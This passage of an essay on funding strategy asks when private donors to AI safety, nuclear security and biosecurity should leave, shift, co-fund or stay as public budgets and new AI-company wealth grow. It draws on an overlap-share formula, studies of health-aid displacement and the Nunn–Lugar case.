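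Safety institutes don't pay people to lobby governments, so the overlap share for advocacy is close to zero. If advocacy stops being neglected, it will be because private donors have funded it.

### New wealth from AI companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the pledges at $112 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share. The title quotes Anthropic's filing, in which the company says the pledges don't legally bind the founders. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much in any year or to whom, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

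Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its employees take part in a separate donation programme, in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society against risks from AI. It didn't say how much would go to each.

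These sums make the field's existing budget look tiny, but they are at very different stages, and most aren't specifically for AI safety.

| Source | Amount | Stage | Specifically for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable pledge | No recipients chosen |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion on 23 November | Shares in the fund; no timetable for grants | No share announced |
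| Anthropic employees | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Pledged; most can't yet give their shares | Each employee chooses |
| Anthropic's match for employees | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Promised under the donation programme | Depends on the employees |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Commitment | Partly; division not announced |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood | $36 million | Granted | Yes |

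Adding up the column of amounts would be misleading because the values are from different days, and Anthropic's share price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. Each $1 change in the price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion, so a $30 move changes it by about $40 billion, more than 50 times the highest estimate of AI safety giving in 2024.

Anthropic's early commitments suggest that much of the money could go to other causes. Canelakes lists $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for studying and dealing with AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. None of this $400 million is for preventing AI catastrophes. The company made these commitments, though, and its founders and employees may choose differently. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises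 Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits hoping for a share are already preparing to expand.

If the founders gave away the $112 billion evenly over 20 years and even a tenth went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year from them, about as much as all philanthropists gave it in 2024.

New giving by the founders matters much more to a donor than the recent growth in public budgets. Suppose the field now has $600 million a year in private money, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, as before. The UK institute's extra £120 million comes to about $53 million a year over three years. If a fifth of that goes to outside researchers whom donors might have funded, the next private dollar does 1.7% less good. If the founders give an extra $560 million a year to the same sort of work as existing donors, it does 48% less good.

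So the argument for leaving a well-funded field could apply to AI safety even if governments spent nothing on it. Donors who mainly give money to established research groups have the most reason to expect that others will soon provide it. But it may still be too early for them to leave, because the groups have to pay salaries until the new money arrives. Most of the pledged shares will stay locked up until well into 2027, and some may then sit for years in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors take a tax deduction now and choose charities later.

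Donors without ties to AI companies may also become more valuable as other funding grows. Critics of the industry fear that Anthropic's founders and staff will favour technical research that helps companies build advanced AI safely over campaigns to slow or stop it. Nobody can check this until the donations are made, but it could happen without bad faith. Most people who joined Anthropic did so because they thought building advanced AI carefully was a good idea, and they'll probably find projects based on that view more convincing. Independent money can matter for work such as Redwood's investigation of a breach involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That work would have been awkward for an investigator who depended on OpenAI's money.

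Private wealth from AI could also disappear much faster than a government budget. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that some existing donors to AI safety, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, also have a lot invested in AI. If so, a crash could hit new and existing donors at the same time.

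If Anthropic's shares fell 80% below the offer price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion. A tenth of that, spread over 20 years, is $112 million a year, somewhat less than the £100 million the UK institute may soon have. Another person who replied to Chen thought this might be fine, because a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and that money for safety was less urgent. That seems right if the technology has stalled. It's less reassuring if the shares fall because a competitor has overtaken Anthropic, since AI could then be advancing as fast as ever with less money to make it safe.

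## How a donor can decide whether to stay, shift or leave

A donor can settle much of the question of whether to leave with a short calculation, in which the overlap share matters far more than the exact size of the government's budget. A donor also has to consider whether private money lets the government spend less. Governments seem to cut their spending when outside donors pay into budgets that officials control, but there is little sign that they do so when donors fund independent groups.

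### The overlap share as a formula

Suppose, as before, that each doubling of the relevant funding does the same amount of good. The value of the next private dollar is then proportional to

1 / (P + sT)

where P is private giving to the field, T is government spending on it and s is the overlap share. If s is 1, every public dollar counts in full, which is how Vasco Grilo treated nuclear security. If s is 0, only private money counts.

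T is $3,993 million, which is Grilo's total of $4.04 billion minus $47 million of private giving. The table shows how much more good the next private dollar does if private giving falls to $30 million, roughly its level after MacArthur left.

| Overlap share | Relevant funding before | Relevant funding after | Rise in the value of the next private dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,040 million | $4,023 million | 0.4% |
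| 10% | $446 million | $429 million | 4% |
| 1% | $87 million | $70 million | 24% |
| 0% | $47 million | $30 million | 57% |

Donors who agree on every total can therefore disagree about whether to leave. Suppose the next dollar did 10% more good in some other cause than in nuclear security before the fall. A donor who thinks the overlap share is 1% should now prefer nuclear security, because a dollar there does 24% more good than it used to, while a donor who thinks the share is 10% should still prefer the other cause.

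Getting T right matters much less. If T is the $2.4 billion in the Department of Energy's nonproliferation account, an overlap share of 1% gives a rise of 31% instead of 24%. A donor who is sure that the share is above 10% doesn't need to know whether it is 40% or 80%, because the rise is small either way.

A donor can estimate the share by going through the public budget line by line and asking which items donors would pay for if the state stopped. Nobody expects a foundation to remove uranium from a foreign reactor or keep an emergency team on call. But a foundation might pay to train nuclear scientists, as the government does through the university group led by Berkeley. That grant is $5 million a year, or about 0.2% of the account, so five grants of that size would bring the share to about 1%.

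The formula leaves out signalling, though donors may also learn from public grants which groups are good. It also leaves out fixed costs. On a logarithmic curve the first dollar always does the most good, but paying for only half a laboratory does no good. Finally, the formula assumes that all projects are equally good. A donor who thinks an agency's overlapping projects are half as good as private ones could count them at half their cost, but can't use the formula to judge whether a particular grant is worth making.

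### Whether private giving lets governments spend less

Staying in a field achieves less if private giving leads the government to reduce its own funding, which is called reverse crowding out. Reverse crowding out could also explain some results that look like ordinary crowding out. If a charity receives large private gifts and small government grants, its donors may have ignored what the government gave, or the government may have given less because it relied on the donors.

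Heutel tested whether donations affect government grants, using the same American tax returns he had used to study the effect of grants on donations. He needed something that changes a charity's donations but gives the government no reason to change its grants, and chose membership dues, which members pay for benefits such as a newsletter. A charity with more members probably also receives more donations, but its dues don't pay for the public good that the government cares about.

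In five of six versions of the analysis, an extra dollar of donations reduced government grants by between 30 cents and $1.90, but none of these estimates was statistically significant. In the sixth, which left out the largest 5% of donations and grants, donations increased government grants, and the estimate was significant at the 10% level. The published version of the study reports no evidence that donations affect government grants.

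That is only partly reassuring, because estimates this imprecise can't rule out a large effect. The instrument may also hide one, because the popularity that brings a charity new members may also lead officials to give it more money. Heutel mentions one earlier study of national totals that found donations reduced grants for some kinds of charity and some kinds of public money.

### What happens when donors pay for health care abroad

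Researchers have much more evidence on foreign aid for health, where outside donors pay for something that governments also pay for. In *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010), Chunling Lu and colleagues compared aid with governments' own health spending from 1995 to 2006. For each dollar of aid a government received, it moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of its own health spending to other uses. Where independent organisations received most of the aid, governments appeared to spend more on health.

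Newspapers reported this as proof that aid replaces government spending. David Roodman disagreed in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that the correlation might be real, but pointed out that governments that spend little on health may attract more aid. Lu and colleagues had tried to correct for this with instruments, but they used so many that the standard test of their validity became unreliable. When Roodman used fewer, they began to fail the test. He also found complete displacement hard to believe, because it would mean that America's huge HIV programme hadn't put a single extra person on treatment.

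In *Retraction* (2012), Batniji and Bendavid withdrew another critique, which had blamed the result on outliers and doubtful data. They had reported the wrong statistical model, and the right one gave an effect similar to the one they were criticising. Their later essay, *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), makes a more useful objection: the average hides large differences between countries. Some governments maintained or raised their health spending as aid grew. Batniji and Bendavid suspect that aid displaces less when it extends a programme than when it pays for something the government was already buying, which is the same idea as the overlap share, seen from the government's side.

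They also point out that displaced money isn't necessarily wasted. A government that receives money for clinics and moves some of its own clinic budget to schools may be serving its people well. A foundation that cares about one risk has less reason to be pleased, because the money has left the field.

Lu's group defended the finding. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, put the displacement at 46 cents per dollar, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon, in *The fungibility of health aid*, added 23 countries and four more years of data and still found significant displacement, but more data can't resolve Roodman's objection about cause and effect.

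The latest study found less displacement in the first year than older studies had estimated, but a similar amount in the long run. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covered 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and counted grants from the Gates Foundation as aid. When aid through a government rose by 1%, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year, with both measured relative to the size of the economy. At the sample's average levels of aid and spending, that is about 16 cents per dollar. In the study's model, about 69% of a change in spending carries over into the following year, so a permanent increase in aid would eventually displace around 50 cents per dollar. The study detected no displacement from aid that bypassed the government. The result for aid through governments is fragile, since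 it disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured everything per person instead of relative to the economy.

The most useful study for a donor thinking of leaving is *Measuring the Displacement and Replacement of Government Health Expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2014), because it looks at rises and falls in aid separately. When aid to a government rose by a dollar, the government cut its own health spending by 62 cents. When aid fell by a dollar, the study found no significant change in that spending. If this is right, a donor who gives a government $10 million a year and then stops can leave the field worse off than before the first gift, because the government cuts $6.2 million a year of its own spending in response to the aid and doesn't restore it afterwards.

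The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. The confidence interval for falling aid is almost two dollars wide, so it includes the possibility that governments replace lost aid just as readily as they displace new aid. Events after the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025 are consistent with the more pessimistic reading. Think Global Health (2025) reported in August that only a handful of countries had raised their funding to help offset the loss, including Nigeria, which added $200 million for its health sector. But poor countries had had only a few months to find the money.

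Reverse crowding out should be rarer in nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety than in health aid, for two reasons. First, aid through governments in Federspiel and Borghi's sample averaged about a sixth of what those governments spent on health themselves, which is too much for a finance minister to overlook. Private nuclear giving is far smaller relative to the public budget, so officials are unlikely to react to it outside joint programmes. Second, donors in these fields mostly fund think tanks, universities and other independent groups, so their giving resembles the kind of aid that displaced little or no government spending.

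### How private research led to the Nunn–Lugar programme

Private money can also cause a government to spend more. The best-known example in nuclear security is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons from the collapsing Soviet Union.

Foundations had supported the underlying research for years. In 1983 Carnegie Corporation began a programme on avoiding nuclear war, which funded arms control research and links between American and Soviet experts (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years for related work, according to *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study for Open Philanthropy (Soskis, 2013). Carnegie and MacArthur then funded the task force behind *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a 1991 study by Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard. *Soviet Nuclear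 Fission* explained how control over Soviet nuclear weapons could break down if the Soviet Union fell apart.

Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow after the failed coup of August 1991 and came home worried and convinced that the United States should help. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending part of the defence budget on this. But the White House gave them little support, other politicians saw the plan as foreign aid, and they withdrew the proposal in mid-November.

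Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two other researchers to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter presented the study, then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides. Two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill 86 to 8 before the end of the month. It allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million in the first year, according to DTRA. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

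Other things besides the study changed in those weeks. Nunn had gained a Republican partner, and his staff were already working on a similar scheme. Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister of atomic energy, were warning senators of the danger themselves. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the foundations' help, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

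Most of the accounts come from Carnegie or from people who took part, and briefings that senators ignored rarely become case studies, so the record may overstate the foundations' influence. Even so, they didn't need much influence to justify the cost. If their work raised the chance of passing the bill that year by only 5 percentage points, it added $20 million in expected public spending in the first year alone. The formula omits this benefit because it treats T as fixed.

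### When to leave

A donor should leave if the government now pays for most of what the donor's grants buy, and the donor knows a better use for the money than anything left in the field. Suppose donors give $20 million a year for a certain kind of AI testing, and a government starts a $50 million programme with an overlap share of 80%. Relevant funding rises from $20 million to $60 million, so the next dollar does a third as much good as before. If a dollar used to do twice as much good there as in the donor's second-choice cause, it now does two-thirds as much, and the donor should move.

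Some people think a successful grant programme normally ends with the government taking over the funding. Graff Zivin, in *Philanthropy plays a vital role in de-risking science investment*, estimates that American philanthropists spend about $16 billion a year on basic science, or 15% to 20% of what the federal government spends. He argues that they can't replace federal funding but can take early risks, so that the government can take over whatever looks promising. His figures, which come mainly from public data on research spending, don't show how often the government does take over.

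The main objection to leaving is that the government often doesn't take over the funding, as Sloan's unfinished work on DNA orders showed. A donor should therefore ask which public budget will pay each of its grantees next year. Leaving is much safer if the donor can name the agency, the programme and the amount than if it knows only that the government spends billions on the field or has become interested in it. The donor should also check which other donors are about to leave.

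### When to shift to work the state won't fund

The overlap share may be high for a donor's current grants but low for other work in the same field. Foundations give about $309 million a year for rapid vaccine development and $38 million for work aimed at the very worst pandemics. Suppose half of the $6.7 billion in American public money goes to the kind of work vaccine donors fund, and only 0.1% goes to the kind the other donors fund. Relevant funding, public and private, is then about $3.7 billion for vaccines and $45 million for the worst pandemics. On these assumptions, a vaccine donor should shift to work on the worst pandemics unless vaccine work is about 80 times as promising in other respects.

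Shifting lets a donor keep staff who know the field, whom it would usually lose by leaving. Carnegie shifted after Congress passed Nunn–Lugar. A foundation could hardly pay to dismantle submarines, but Carnegie could support a group that worked with Russia to prevent a breakdown in the Russian nuclear complex and find peaceful work for weapons scientists. Carnegie also paid for nonproliferation research and teaching inside Russia, which helped build a community of experts there.

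Hopeless projects also have a low overlap share, and the formula gives the next dollar spent on them an enormous value. A donor looking for a low share therefore needs to find a reason other than quality for the state's refusal to fund a project, such as a ministry's dislike of criticism. If an agency turned down a new air filter after testing it, the donor should probably find out what the tests showed.

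### When to co-fund

Co-funding suits a donor who wants something that only the state can provide, such as secret data, access to unreleased AI models or the authority to convene other governments. It can also work when neither side would pay for a project alone. Carnegie did some co-funding in the 1990s, when it played a supporting role in an American government programme to keep nuclear weapons and expertise from leaking out of the former Soviet Union.

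The objection is that the state may contribute less because the donor gives more. If the state cut its share of a joint research fund by 46 cents for each donated dollar, the figure from health aid, a donor who added $5 million would increase the total by only $2.7 million. Many donors try to prevent this by requiring the government to contribute. A donor official interviewed for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* said the government had to contribute at least 25% of the amount the donor was providing. But some Senegalese officials thought outside money led the government to cut its own health budget anyway, while others denied it.

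An agency can easily satisfy a matching rule without spending anything new. Suppose it already spends $10 million a year on outside AI safety research, and a donor offers $5 million if the agency matches it. The agency can move $5 million of its existing grants into the joint fund and call that its contribution. So the agreement should cover the agency's whole budget for that kind of research as well as the fund. Before pledging to a fund like the Alignment Project, a donor should find out what the government would have spent on outside researchers without partners.

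The United States has applied a broader rule of this kind to health aid. In late 2025 and early 2026, it signed agreements with 15 African governments that require them to raise their own health spending over five years to receive American money, according to Think Global Health. This requirement makes it harder to shuffle money between programmes, but the amounts can still be wrong. *Tracking the "America First" Bilateral Health Agreements* found gaps between what countries need and what the two sides have promised.

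Strict control over the money may not be the best protection either. Sweeney and colleagues found that governments may have displaced less aid when donors pooled it to support a whole health sector. They had expected more displacement, since pooling gives governments more freedom over how to use the aid. One possible reason for the result is that donors who plan a budget with a ministry can see what it is spending.

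### When to stay until public money lasts

New public programmes can disappear quickly, so a donor may do well to keep funding a group for a few years after the government starts to. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good in the donor's best alternative, and 0.6 units at the group if the government keeps funding it. If the government cancels its grant and the group would close without private support, a dollar there does two units. A donor who must choose before knowing whether the government will cancel should stay if the chance of cancellation is above about 29%, which isn't high for a programme that depends on a yearly budget or one enthusiastic minister.

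A donor has less reason to stay if it can return before the group is harmed by losing government money. A foundation could spend its money elsewhere, keep a reserve and promise the group emergency support if the government grant ends. That promise may be almost as good as a regular grant for a group with a few months of savings, but it is a poor substitute if the group would lose experienced staff while waiting for the trustees to meet. New donors can take even longer, as MacArthur's former grantees found.

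The objection to staying is that a cautious donor can always find a reason to wait another year, because public money never looks completely safe. Meanwhile the donor's money does less good than it could elsewhere, and the agency may come to expect someone else to cover its cuts. The donor can avoid this by deciding in advance what would count as durable public funding, and by telling the grantee. Funding in two consecutive budgets may not be enough. The American budget for global health was $12.4 billion in both 2024 and 2025, and the White House then asked for about 70% less. Congress approved $9.42 billion, as Health Policy Watch reports. A donor who had also waited to see whether the funding lasted through a change of president would have been better prepared.
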